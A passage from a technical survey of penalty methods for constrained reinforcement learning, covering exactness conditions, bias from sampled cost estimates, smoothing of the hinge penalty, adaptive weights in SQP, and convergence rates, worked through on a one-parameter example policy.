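for some μ > 0. The left side is then at least c, so the slope is at least √(2cμ). The cost may have stationary points that are not minima, but only where the policy respects the limit. With several limits, the gradients of two violated costs could also cancel each other, even if neither is zero. A sufficient condition is that the gradients of all the constraints remain linearly independent, by a fixed margin, at every violating point.

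Yang and colleagues argue that all penalty methods need an assumption of this kind, because first-order methods cannot generally solve the problem without one. They suggest a weaker version of the assumption for training that starts from a policy within the limit. If the steps are small enough to keep every violation below some c, the slope condition has to hold only for violations below c.

This helps considerably in the running example. The one-parameter network, whose cost has slope p(1 − p), fails the full condition only near p = 1. If training never goes above p = 0.5, the cost's slope is at least 0.21 at every violating point, and the reward's slope is at most 0.25. Any weight above 0.25/0.21 ≈ 1.19 is then enough, which is close to the true threshold of 1. However, the designer must know a safe starting policy, and noisy updates may move the policy outside this range.

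Even the full condition leads only to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point, which may not be the best permitted policy. In the θ² network, θ = 0 is such a point because the reward has zero slope there. Training that starts exactly at θ = 0 never earns any reward.

### Global convergence from hidden convexity

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He assume a different structure in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* and prove convergence to the global optimum. Their method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), trains an agent to explore by maximizing the entropy of the occupancy measure, which is highest when the agent visits all states and actions equally often. The constraint can be any smooth convex function of the occupancy measure, including a limit on expected cumulative cost.

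The problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the parameters θ, a property called hidden convexity. To make use of it, the proof needs several assumptions:

- The policy is a softmax of scores that vary smoothly with θ.
- Near each θ, the occupancy measure determines the parameters, and a small change in it requires at most a proportional change in θ.
- If a small share α of the optimal occupancy measure replaces the same share of the current one, parameters near θ can produce the mixture.
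- The objective and the constraint are smooth functions of the occupancy measure.
- The duality gap is zero and some finite multiplier attains it. This is weaker than the Slater condition.

Entropy is not smooth where an occupancy is zero, so the appendix also treats a smoothed version.

These assumptions rule out bad stationary points. Let G be the amount by which a policy's penalized objective falls short of the value at the constrained optimum. By convexity, mixing in a share α of the optimal occupancy measure reduces this shortfall by at least αG. This requires changing θ by at most αK, for some constant K. For small α, the objective therefore improves by at least G/K per unit change in θ, so the gradient's length is at least G/K. The gradient can be zero only if G is zero or negative, so gradient training cannot stop at a policy worse than the constrained optimum.

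The left-right network fails the mixing assumption. Mixing 90 percent of "always right" with 10 percent of "always left" would produce an agent that never changes sides within an episode. The network can only randomize each choice independently, so if it goes left with probability 0.1 each time, it changes sides in 18 percent of episodes.

The appendix verifies the parameter assumptions for a softmax table with bounded parameters, provided that every state has a positive probability of being the initial state. Deep networks generally do not satisfy these assumptions. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the occupancy measure does not determine the parameters. This may be harmless, because the argument above requires only that some nearby parameters produce the mixture. It is a more serious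 problem if the network is too small to produce the mixture at all.

### What PGP proves about penalties

The main theorem uses a quadratic penalty, not a hinge. For a final policy within ε of the constrained optimum and with an expected violation of at most ε, the weight is

β = (λ* + 1)(λ* + √(λ*² + 2))/ε.

With λ* = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 546. The weight grows as 1/ε because a quadratic penalty leaves a violation of order λ*/β.

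The guarantee covers the last policy of the run. Earlier results for this problem covered only averages over the run, in which one policy's slack can offset another's violation. The new guarantee holds in expectation over the randomness of training, so a single run may violate the limit by more than ε. The theorem requires about ε⁻² updates with about ε⁻⁴ episodes each, or about ε⁻⁶ episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Before constants, that is roughly a million episodes for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. The experiments suggest that such large batches are not necessary in practice.

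The proof relies on the concavity and smoothness of entropy. Expected reward is also concave and smooth, so the argument should extend to ordinary CMDPs, but the count of ε⁻⁶ may not. In a softmax table with two actions, changing an action's probability p slightly requires a parameter change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. An entropy objective usually keeps every probability well above zero, so this factor stays bounded. With an ordinary reward, some optimal policy is deterministic in almost every state, and approaching it within ε may require probabilities of order ε, which makes the factor grow as 1/ε. The number of updates and the batch size both contain the square of this factor, so the same formulas give about ε⁻¹⁰ or worse. The theorem for softmax tables gives ε⁻⁶ even for a deterministic optimum, but its proof treats this factor as a constant.

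PGP handles noisy cost estimates by turning the penalty's gradient into a reward. It estimates the occupancy measure from a batch of episodes and calculates how the penalized objective would change if the agent visited each state and action slightly more often. It then uses these values as rewards in an ordinary policy gradient estimate from the same batch. Applied to the running example, the method would give the risky action a reward of

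1 − 2β · max(0, p̂ − 0.3),

where p̂ is the share of risky actions in the batch. The estimate is still biased, because p̂ and the policy gradient come from the same episodes. However, the theorem bounds the bias by one term that shrinks exponentially with episode length and another that shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the number of episodes per batch.

This bound requires the calculated rewards to change smoothly with the estimated occupancy measure, which they don't with a hinge. In the running example, a hinge would give the risky action a reward of 1 if p̂ is below 0.3 and 1 − κ if p̂ is above 0.3, so a tiny sampling error near the limit could change the reward by κ.

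The appendix proves a separate result for the hinge when the algorithm knows the constraint values and subgradients exactly, so the result does not cover costs estimated from samples. Under a stronger form of hidden convexity, a constant weight of 2λ* + 2 (4 when λ* = 1) is sufficient for any ε. Unlike PGP, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the squared distance from the current parameters in each round, which makes the penalized problem concave, and then solves that problem approximately with subgradient steps. It needs about ε⁻³ evaluations. For nonsmooth problems, the same appendix gives ε⁻⁶ evaluations with a quadratic penalty, whose weight must still grow as 1/ε.

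## Sampling noise: why a hinge on estimated cost is biased

During training, the algorithm knows only the average cost Ĉ of a batch of n episodes, which differs from J_C by chance.

With a linear penalty, this noise does not change the objective or its optimum, though small batches make training noisier. The expected value of w(Ĉ − d) is w(J_C − d) for any batch size, even a single episode, and the policy gradient estimate is also unbiased.

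With a hinge, the noise does change the objective. The inequality between the per-episode hinge and the hinge on the average cost also holds for batch averages:

E[max(0, Ĉ − d)] ≥ max(0, J_C − d).

This is Jensen's inequality for the hinge, and the difference between the two sides is the Jensen bias. It is zero only if the estimated cost of every batch falls on the same side of the limit. Otherwise, a policy within the limit is still penalized for batches that exceed it by chance, and no batch has a negative penalty to offset those penalties.

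Suppose the policy is exactly at the limit and the cost of an episode has standard deviation σ. For large n, Ĉ − d is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation, and half of this comes from batches above the limit. The average hinge is therefore about σ/√(2πn), although the true hinge is zero. Halving the bias takes four times as many episodes.

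### Batches of four episodes

In the running example, a batch of four episodes with at most one risky action has an average cost of 0.25 or less, so its hinge is zero. Two, three and four risky actions give hinges of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected batch hinge:

H(p) = 1.2p²(1 − p)² + 1.8p³(1 − p) + 0.7p⁴ = 1.2p² − 0.6p³ + 0.1p⁴.

At p = 0.3 this is 0.093, close to the 0.091 that the normal approximation gives. The objective p − κH(p) has its maximum where κH′(p) = 1, with

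H′(p) = 2.4p − 1.8p² + 0.4p³.

This slope rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so every weight above 1 has exactly one optimum. The table compares that optimum with the one for batches of 100.

| Weight κ | Best p, exact cost | Best p, batches of 4 | Best p, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

With batches of four, only a weight of κ ≈ 1.76 gives p = 0.3. A weight of 1.2 is above the exactness threshold of 1, yet the policy exceeds the limit by 0.24. With a weight of 20, the policy loses 93 percent of the attainable reward. Larger batches reduce both errors, but the optimum still depends on the weight.

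The reason is that averaging over noise rounds off the kink. Let s = σ/√n be the standard deviation of the batch average, and suppose it is roughly constant near the limit. As J_C rises, the expected hinge then rises at the rate Φ((J_C − d)/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This rate is the share of batches that exceed the limit. It climbs gradually from 0 to 1, where the exact hinge jumps, and it equals 1/2 at the limit. Training balances κ times this rate against the reward gained per unit of cost, which is about λ* near the limit, so it ends at

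J_C ≈ d + s · Φ⁻¹(λ*/κ).

Weights between λ* and 2λ* lead to violations, and weights above 2λ* leave part of the limit unused. A weight of about 2λ* is correct for large batches (1.95 for batches of 100 in the example), but choosing it requires knowing λ*.

A bound that does not assume normal noise shows the same tradeoff. Let b be the Jensen bias at the constrained optimum. The best policy for the batch hinge has a true penalized score within κb of the best possible, so by the earlier inequality its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most κb/(κ − λ*). Its reward is at most κb below that of the constrained optimum. Raising κ lowers the bound on the violation toward b but increases the bound on lost reward in proportion to κ.

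*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the bias for smooth functions. It replaces a constraint g ≤ 0 with ωφ(g/ω) ≤ 0, where φ is convex and a smaller ω makes the function curve more sharply. With a batch of n samples, the bias is at most the variance of a single sample divided by 2nω. For a fixed ω, this bound shrinks as 1/n, faster than the hinge's bias, which shrinks as 1/√n when the expected cost is exactly at its limit. But the bound goes to infinity as ω approaches zero if the batch size stays fixed. The classical version of the method drives ω to zero, so the paper sets a positive minimum for ω.

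In that method, the bias can only make the constraint stricter, because any point that satisfies the overestimated constraint also satisfies the true one. A fixed-weight penalty lacks this guarantee because its optimum depends on the slope of the penalty, and noise lowers that slope just above the limit and raises it just below.

### Three ways to estimate the gradient

Training needs a gradient of the penalty, and algorithms estimate it in ways that lead to different policies. One way is to treat the whole batch as a single long episode whose cost is the batch hinge. The policy gradient is then

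max(0, Ĉ − d) · Σᵢ ∇ log π_θ(episode i),

where the last factor sums ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps of episode i. This is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected batch hinge, so training heads for the optima in the table above. It is also very noisy, because the costs of all the other episodes affect the multiplier for each one.

A more common choice is a gate. The algorithm checks whether Ĉ exceeds d, and if so it subtracts κ times an ordinary estimate of ∇J_C. If the gate and the gradient come from independent batches, the expected penalty term is

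κ · Pr(Ĉ > d) · ∇J_C.

If the gate and the cost gradient are estimated from the same batch, their covariance adds another term. In the running example, batches with many risky actions open the gate and also produce large cost gradients, so the average push against the risky action is stronger. With the basic REINFORCE estimate and batches of four, κ∇J_C is multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)³ if the batch is shared and by 6p² − 8p³ + 3p⁴ if the batches are independent. With small steps, training settles where κ times this factor equals 1.

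| Estimate, batches of 4 | p at κ = 1.2 | p at κ = 2 | p at κ = 20 | Weight that gives p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the expected batch hinge | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.76 |
| Gate and gradient from the same batch | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| Gate from an independent batch | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 2.87 |

Using an independent batch removes the covariance but not the bias, because the gate is still wrongly open in some batches and wrongly closed in others. At κ = 2, this change turns a cautious policy into one that exceeds the limit. With batches of 100, the three estimates give values of p within 0.01 of one another at each of these weights.

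In supervised learning, the data do not depend on the parameters, so the gate and gradient from one batch together give the exact gradient of that batch's hinge. A policy's parameters, however, also affect which episodes occur. *Stochastic Approximation for Expectation Objective and Expectation Inequality-Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) notes that when the data depend on the parameters in this way, differentiating only the sampled quantity may give a biased gradient.

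Subtracting a constant baseline from the costs is a standard way to reduce noise, and it normally leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. But if the gate is computed from the same batch, the baseline changes the expected gradient, because the gate is correlated with the actions. In the running example, using the true average cost as the baseline raises the weight that gives p = 0.3 from 1.52 to 1.91.

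With an independent gate, training that converges ends where ∇J_R = κ Pr(Ĉ > d) ∇J_C. This is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition for a constrained problem, so the final policy is a stationary point of that problem. But the problem's cost limit is the policy's own cost, which the designer did not choose.

### Remedies and what they cost

The available remedies reduce the bias, but no estimate from a fixed number of episodes can remove it completely. In the running example, the expected value of any estimate computed from n episodes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and the hinge is not a polynomial because it has a kink.

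The simplest remedy is to use larger batches. Under the normal approximation, bringing the policy's expected cost within 0.01 of the limit takes about 2,000 episodes per update at κ = 1.2 and about 5,700 at κ = 20.

**A running estimate** reuses earlier batches. After each update, the algorithm sets

u ← (1 − γ)u + γĈ

and opens the gate when u exceeds d. While the policy stays the same, u is as accurate as an average of (2 − γ)/γ batches. With γ = 0.01, batches of four are worth about 800 episodes. But u also lags about 100 updates behind, so if the policy changes quickly, the gate opens and closes late and the cost oscillates around the limit.

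Yang and colleagues reduce the lag by evaluating the constraint on the same samples at the current and previous parameters and adding a multiple of the difference to u. The batch size can then stay constant. They note that estimating the constraint from each batch alone gives no convergence guarantee. The tracking error vanishes if γ and the ratio of the step size to √γ both go to zero. At any fixed accuracy, u may still fluctuate around the limit, and controlling this requires small steps.

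Liu and Xu (2025) **reduce variance with occasional large batches** in *A SPIDER-Type Stochastic Subgradient Method for Expectation-Constrained Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*. Between large batches, they update the constraint estimate with differences measured on small batches. They also replace the gate with a narrow ramp of width ν, so an error of e in the estimated cost changes the ramp's value by at most e/ν, whereas it could flip the gate.

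To reach accuracy ε, their method needs about ε⁻⁴ sampled gradients but ε⁻⁶ sampled constraint values, so most of the data goes into measuring whether the limit holds. A competing method that repeatedly checks feasibility needs ε⁻⁸ constraint values. The method in *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a running estimate with momentum and a smoothed hinge, and needs about ε⁻⁵ iterations.

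The corrections based on differences assume that a small change in the parameters changes the sampled cost only slightly, which can fail when actions are discrete. Suppose each sample in the running example is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the risky action if the number is below p. Moving from p to q flips the cost in a fraction |p − q| of samples, so the mean squared change is |p − q|, while the theory requires it to be of order (p − q)². Reweighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies makes the mean squared change (p − q)²/p, which is acceptable unless p is close to zero. In long episodes, though, this ratio is a product of many factors and can vary enormously.

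Separate samples remove the bias for some smooth penalties. *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) splits each batch into independent halves to estimate a squared penalty. For a cost constraint, the product of the two halves' deviations, (Ĉ₁ − d)(Ĉ₂ − d), has expected value (J_C − d)². This penalizes policies below the limit as well as above it, so it suits equality constraints. A quadratic penalty on violations alone contains max(0, J_C − d), so its estimate is biased even with separate samples.

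A learned cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, makes the estimate less noisy by pooling data from many updates. The state-wise exact penalty for autonomous driving relies on one. The critic's drawback is systematic error, which larger batches of episodes may not remove. A constant error moves the kink to the wrong place without rounding it off as random error does. If a critic underestimates the average cost by 0.05 in the running example, training ends at p = 0.35 for every κ above 1.

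### Penalty weights set from noisy data

These remedies take κ as given. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a family of methods for constrained optimization, adjusts the weight during the run. At each step, an SQP method approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, and solves this simpler problem for a direction. To judge progress when minimizing f subject to c(x) = 0, it uses a merit function

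τf(x) + |c(x)|,

which is an exact penalty with weight 1/τ. A direction that removes the violation may make f worse by some predicted amount a. The merit function then improves only if τa is less than |c|, so the algorithm lowers τ whenever it is too large for this. With exact gradients and suitable constraints, τ eventually stops at a small enough value.

*Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Nonlinear Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Berahas, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) studied the case where the gradient of f is noisy. The prediction a is then noisy too, and τ can settle at an adequate value, remain too large forever, or shrink to zero.

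They show that τ has zero probability of staying too large if, at every step, the noisy prediction has at least some fixed chance of being as pessimistic as the true one. That chance is one half for normally distributed gradient noise. Pessimistic predictions lower τ, and enough of them occur over an infinite run. If the gradient errors are bounded, τ also does not shrink to zero.

The rule never raises τ again, so a single bad gradient can leave the penalty weight permanently too large. In SQP the excess weight mainly shortens the steps, but with a hinge on a batch average it would also make the policy too cautious.

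The experiments by Berahas and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a fixed weight instead. They ran a stochastic subgradient method on the exact penalty for 49 test problems and tried eleven weights on each, from 1 to 10^10. The best weights were spread roughly evenly over that range.

Adapting the weight adds little to the theoretical iteration count. *Worst-Case Complexity of an SQP Method for Nonlinear Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Curtis, O'Neill and Robinson, 2021) proves that about ε⁻⁴ iterations suffice if the algorithm starts with an adequate τ. If it has to find one from noisy gradients, the same bound holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. When large gradient errors are sufficiently rare, the number of reductions in τ grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of iterations.

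According to *A Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Optimization Algorithm for Nonlinear Equality Constrained Optimization* (2021), τ shrinks to zero only if the gradient estimates diverge or the constraint gradients approach linear dependence. For inequality constraints, *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Method for Optimization with Stochastic Objective Functions* (2023) notes that noise removes the usual guarantee that the penalty weight stays bounded, and proposes an update rule that keeps it bounded with probability one.

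All these results assume that the algorithm can evaluate the constraints exactly, which is impossible for an expected cost. Shen, Zeng and Zhou (2025) drop this assumption in *Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Solving Expectation Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization Problems* and find that the search directions become biased. With one parameter and one constraint, the step is minus the estimated violation divided by its estimated slope, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Their method needs the variance of its estimates to shrink over time to converge exactly, which in practice means growing batches. It also updates τ more conservatively.

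Their theory also assumes that the estimated constraint gradients stay away from zero. In the running example, REINFORCE without a baseline gives a cost gradient of exactly zero when all four actions in a batch are safe. At p = 0.3, this happens in 24 percent of batches.

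## Smoothing the kink: convergence rates and the exactness lost

Even with exact costs, the gradient's jump at the limit can keep training from converging. In the running example with κ = 2, the penalized objective has slope 1 at every p below 0.3 and slope −1 at every p above it, so training with a step size of 0.01 moves p back and forth across the limit forever.

A large weight makes this chatter lopsided. With κ = 20, the slope above the limit is −19, so one update takes the policy from p = 0.305 to 0.115, and returning takes 19 more updates. The average over this cycle is 0.21, even though the penalty is exact and there is no noise. A smaller step size narrows the cycle proportionally.

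The jump also makes the length of the gradient useless as a measure of progress. Yang and colleagues give the example of minimizing |x|, whose gradient has length 1 at every point except the solution, however close. Proofs for kinked functions therefore use the Moreau envelope. For a loss φ, it is

φ_θ(x) = min over y of [ φ(y) + |y − x|²/(2θ) ].

If the gradient of the Moreau envelope at x has length at most ε, then the point y that attains the minimum defining the envelope lies within θε of x and is stationary to within ε for the original function. By this measure p = 0.301 is nearly a solution, because it is close to p = 0.3, which is a solution.

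### Huber and softplus smoothing

Another approach replaces the hinge with a smooth function that differs from it noticeably only near the limit. Let v = J_C − d be the excess cost and μ the width of the smoothed region. Two common choices are

Huber: 0 if v ≤ 0; v²/(2μ) if 0 ≤ v ≤ μ; v − μ/2 if v ≥ μ

Softplus: μ ln(1 + e^(v/μ)).

The slope of the Huber function rises linearly from 0 at the limit to 1 at a distance μ above it. The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−v/μ)), is already 1/2 at the limit. The Huber function is at most μ/2 below the hinge, and softplus is at most 0.69μ above it.

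At the optimum, κ times the slope equals λ*, the reward gained per unit of cost. Huber smoothing therefore leaves a violation of μλ*/κ, and softplus moves the optimum to an excess cost of −μ ln(κ/λ* − 1). In the running example, where λ* = 1, this gives:

| Weight κ | Huber, μ = 0.05 | Softplus, μ = 0.05 | Huber, μ = 0.005 | Softplus, μ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.342 | 0.380 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
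| 2 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.303 | 0.153 | 0.300 | 0.285 |

With Huber smoothing, the policy always exceeds the limit slightly, and a larger penalty weight reduces the excess. With softplus, the policy can end up above or below the limit, and only κ = 2λ* gives the correct policy.

Softplus has the same effect as sampling noise, because averaging the hinge over logistic noise of scale μ gives exactly the softplus function. A width of 0.05 shifts the optimum about as much as estimating the cost from batches of 25 episodes. If the cost is also noisy, the two variances add, so making the width much smaller than the noise has little benefit. With batches of 100 episodes and κ = 20, halving a width of 0.01 changes the optimal p by only about 0.004.

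The Huber function is the average of hinges whose limits are spread evenly between d and d + μ. A designer can therefore remove the violation by tightening the limit by μ. The optimum then stays within the true limit for every κ above λ*, although the reward is lower. With κ = 2 and μ = 0.05, the running example ends at p = 0.275 and loses 0.025 in reward.

The textbook *Parallel Optimization* (2026) states the general result for Huber smoothing, which it calls the linear-quadratic penalty. The smoothed solution may differ from the constrained one, but the error has a bound that depends on the penalty and smoothing parameters. *On the Softplus Penalty for Constrained Convex Optimization* (2023) likewise proves exactness only when the smoothing width is zero, for penalty weights above a bound that depends on the Lagrange multipliers.

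Other kinds of smooth penalty can remain exact. *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) proves that one such penalty is exact if and only if the ordinary kinked penalty is. But its threshold weight grows like the square of the kinked penalty's, so a problem that needs a weight of 100 with the kinked penalty may need a weight on the order of 10,000 with the smooth one.

### Width, accuracy and step size

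Within the smoothed region, the Huber penalty is a quadratic penalty with weight β = κ/(2μ). Its advantage over an ordinary quadratic penalty is that its slope stops growing once it reaches κ. With κ = 2 and μ = 0.05, β is 20. At p = 1, the ordinary quadratic penalty with this weight has a slope of 28, while the Huber penalty has a slope of 2.

A quadratic penalty's weight must grow as 1/ε. Yang and colleagues calculate that, with this penalty, existing methods would need about ε⁻¹² iterations when the problem's own functions have kinks. Huber smoothing needs a width of order ε, but its penalty weight can stay constant.

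A smaller width still requires smaller steps, because the slope changes by κ over a distance μ. In the running example, gradient steps on the Huber penalty settle only if the step size is below 2μ/κ, and larger steps bring back the chatter. This limit is 0.05 for κ = 2 and μ = 0.05, and 0.0005 if μ is a hundred times smaller.

With sampled costs, the proofs require even smaller steps. For accuracy ε, Liu and Xu use Huber smoothing with steps of order ε². SONEX, a single-loop momentum method by Chen and colleagues, uses steps of order ε³. Yang and colleagues keep the kink and use steps of order ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, these step sizes are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, ignoring constant factors.

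### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Smoothing does little harm when the algorithm can evaluate the constraints exactly. *First-Order Smoothed Exact-Penalty Methods for Equality-Constrained Regularized Nonconvex Optimization* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles smooth equality constraints g(x) = 0 with a smoothed version of the penalty κ|g(x)|. Each step of the method replaces f and g with linear approximations, adds a term that discourages large moves, and solves the resulting convex problem approximately.

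Smoothing the penalty loses exactness only where |g(x)| is below μ. Elsewhere, the smoothed penalty has the same gradient as the kinked one, so with a large enough weight, every nearly stationary point violates the constraint by less than μ. The method needs about ε⁻² evaluations, which matches the lower bound for smooth nonconvex problems without constraints.

Sampling considerably increases the computation needed. *Complexity of Single Loop Algorithms for Nonlinear Programming* (Alacaoglu and Wright, 2023) compares three kinds of equality constraint when the objective is known only from samples. Its methods need about ε⁻³ samples if the constraints are linear and known, ε⁻⁴ if they are nonlinear and known, and ε⁻⁵ if they are averages that must also be estimated from samples. A limit on a policy's expected cost resembles the last case.

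The table compares the main results. A function is "weakly convex" if adding a large enough multiple of |x|² makes it convex. Such a function can have kinks that point downward, as in |x|, but not upward. An ε-KKT point satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to within ε, and a "nearly" ε-KKT point lies within a distance of order ε of one. The rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Problem | Penalty | Condition on the constraints | Rate | Point reached |
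|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Weakly convex, sampled inequalities | Hinge, constant weight | Violation has a minimum slope at every violating point | ε⁻⁶ iterations | Nearly ε-KKT |
| Liu and Xu | Weakly convex, sampled inequalities, bounded domain | Huber, constant weight | Uniform version of the Slater condition | ε⁻⁴ subgradients, ε⁻⁶ constraint values | Nearly ε-KKT |
| Chen and colleagues, SONEX | Smooth, sampled inequalities | Huber, constant weight | Independent constraint gradients at every violating point | ε⁻⁵ iterations | ε-KKT |
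| Chen and colleagues, ALEXR2 | Weakly convex, sampled inequalities | Huber, constant weight | Same as SONEX | ε⁻⁵ iterations | Nearly ε-KKT |
| Zuo and colleagues | Smooth, exactly known equalities | Smoothed norm, constant weight | Minimum slope relative to the violation, near the feasible set | ε⁻² evaluations | ε-KKT |
| Alacaoglu and Wright | Smooth, sampled equalities | Quadratic, growing weight | Minimum slope relative to the violation, at every point | ε⁻⁵ samples | ε-KKT |

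The stochastic guarantees hold on average over training runs or with high probability, usually for an iterate drawn at random from the run. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, for example, the selected iterate is nearly stationary on average, and a nearby point meets the constraints with probability 1 − O(ε).

A constant weight κ is practical only if it is not too large, because the iteration bound for the unsmoothed hinge grows as κ⁶. Doubling κ for safety multiplies the bound by 64. The required weight is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the minimum slope of the violation, so the bound at that weight grows as δ⁻⁶. The bounds by Chen and colleagues grow as δ⁻⁴.

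Liu and Xu's method needs large batches because the slope of the Huber penalty must be accurate to within ε. Since μ is of order ε, the estimated cost must be accurate to order ε², which takes a batch of order ε⁻⁴. In the running example, a standard error of ε² takes about 2,100 episodes for ε = 0.1 and 21 million for ε = 0.01. On fairness and classification problems, their method still needed up to 466 times fewer passes through the data than the competing algorithms.

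*MoSSP* (2026) finds that a nearly feasible starting point reduces the complexity of its momentum-based penalty method from ε⁻⁵ to ε⁻⁴. Without such a start, the penalty weight grows as the fifth root of the number of iterations, so the penalty is not exact. *Prox-PEP* (2026) applies an exact penalty only to equality constraints and keeps inequalities as constraints, so its theory does not cover a hinge penalty on a cost limit.

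Adding multiplier updates to a penalty method has not yet improved the proven convergence rates. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) combines the two and also guarantees approximate second-order conditions, which exclude some saddle points. Because the problem is nonconvex, the multiplier updates bring no benefit in its analysis, although they may help in practice.

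Convex problems are much easier. When the objective is strongly convex and the convex constraints can be evaluated exactly, Rajoriya and colleagues' algorithm needs about 1/e² samples to reduce the expected squared distance from the optimum to e². By contrast, an ε-KKT point of a nonconvex problem may be far from any good solution.

For example, in the one-parameter network, the slope of the reward at p = 0.01 is 0.0099 and the constraint holds, so this policy is a 0.01-KKT point with a multiplier of zero. It earns a reward of 0.01, while the constrained optimum earns 0.3.

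### Which assumptions a neural policy meets

The methods for sampled inequalities assume that the data distribution does not depend on the parameters. This assumption holds for the fixed datasets used in the papers' experiments, but not for episodes generated by the policy being trained.

A simulator can replay the same random numbers for two policies, so that the randomness again has a fixed distribution. But with discrete actions, the mean squared change in the sampled cost is then proportional to the change in the policy. Most of these proofs need it to be at most proportional to the square of that change.

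For Liu and Xu's method, this weakens the corrections between large batches. Each step of order ε² would add an error of order ε² to a sampled correction, but the limit in the proof is of order ε⁴. With the best batch sizes, the method would then need about ε⁻⁷ constraint values instead of ε⁻⁶. Estimating the cost of every policy from scratch would take about ε⁻⁸.

ALEXR2, the double-loop method by Chen and colleagues, does not need the condition on squared changes, so it may suit discrete actions better if a policy gradient estimate can replace its sampled subgradient.

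If costs are bounded and γ is below 1, the variance of an episode's discounted cost is bounded, but the variance of the gradient also depends on the policy. For an action drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean has variance 1/s². This is 100 for s = 0.1 and 10,000 for s = 0.01, so it grows past any fixed bound as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. Setting a minimum value for s prevents this but also restricts the policy.

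Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, have smooth outputs as long as their parameters stay bounded. ReLU networks may not even be weakly convex, because a negative output weight turns a unit's convex kink into a concave one. Averaging over continuous states and actions often smooths such kinks, but the designer has to establish this before applying the theorems.

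Even the one-parameter network fails the slope condition near p = 1. Yang and colleagues found that their full-rank condition held along the training path in their experiments. A designer can do a similar check for a policy by tracking the length of the estimated cost gradient whenever the policy breaks the limit, but this gives no assurance before training.

Smoothing can still be useful for networks despite these gaps. Because the smoothed penalty has a continuous gradient, Chen and colleagues could use momentum and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize driving conditions without losing accuracy on older tasks. SONEX improved accuracy on the new tasks more than a squared hinge did, with similar constraint violations. Chen and colleagues left out the unsmoothed hinge method because its plain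 gradient steps failed to train the Transformer network.

### A smoothed penalty in reinforcement learning

*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents EPO, an algorithm that trains policies with a softplus penalty. EPO applies a linear penalty to small violations, a quadratic penalty to large ones, and an equal mixture of the two to those in between. Gao, Ding and colleagues prove that the global optimum of the unsmoothed version solves the constrained problem if the penalty is linear and its weight w exceeds the largest multiplier.

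The practical version replaces the excess cost v with ln(1 + e^v), which is softplus with a fixed width of 1. The paper's μ is the inverse of the weight, not a width. The practical version also multiplies the penalty by w·e^v and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. For this version, Gao and colleagues claim only that the policy converges to the feasible region.

The running example shows why they cannot claim more. Near the limit, where the penalty is linear, training settles where

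w · e^(2v)/(1 + e^v) = 1.

If the costs are not rescaled, w = 2 gives p = 0.3, but w = 1.2 gives p = 0.65, and any weight w above about 3.2 gives p = 0. EPO raises w during training. For large w, the solution is roughly v = −½ ln w, so quadrupling w lowers the target cost by about 0.7.

How much this matters depends on the units. Costs in the running example range from 0 to 1, so a width of 1 is very large. The paper's simulated robot tasks have a cost limit of 25. If the excess were in raw cost units and λ* were 1, a weight of 20 would leave only 1.4 of the 25 units unused. But Gao and colleagues normalize the excess cost with recent data, so the width in the original units can change as the policy learns. Some normalization is necessary, because otherwise the factor e^v would multiply the weight by about 22,000 for a policy 10 units above the limit.

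On one navigation task, they found that training was more stable with the smooth penalty than with a version that keeps the kink, especially near the limit. They attribute this to the gradient information the smooth penalty provides there. Part of that gradient comes from penalizing policies that still respect the limit, which also moves the optimum below it. Shrinking the width as w grows would keep the optimum closer to the limit but require smaller steps.

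## Benchmark experiments with fixed penalty weights

Theory predicts that, with a fixed weight, a linear penalty will match the cost limit only by coincidence, a hinge penalty will bring the cost close to a binding limit if its weight is above the threshold, and a quadratic penalty will leave a small violation.

### Linear penalties on six robot tasks

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25 percent. At each step they subtracted a weight times the torque from the reward, and they trained each policy with PPO for a million steps. They compared four fixed weights with their own method, RCPO, which adjusts the weight during training. Each table cell gives the final torque, then the reward.

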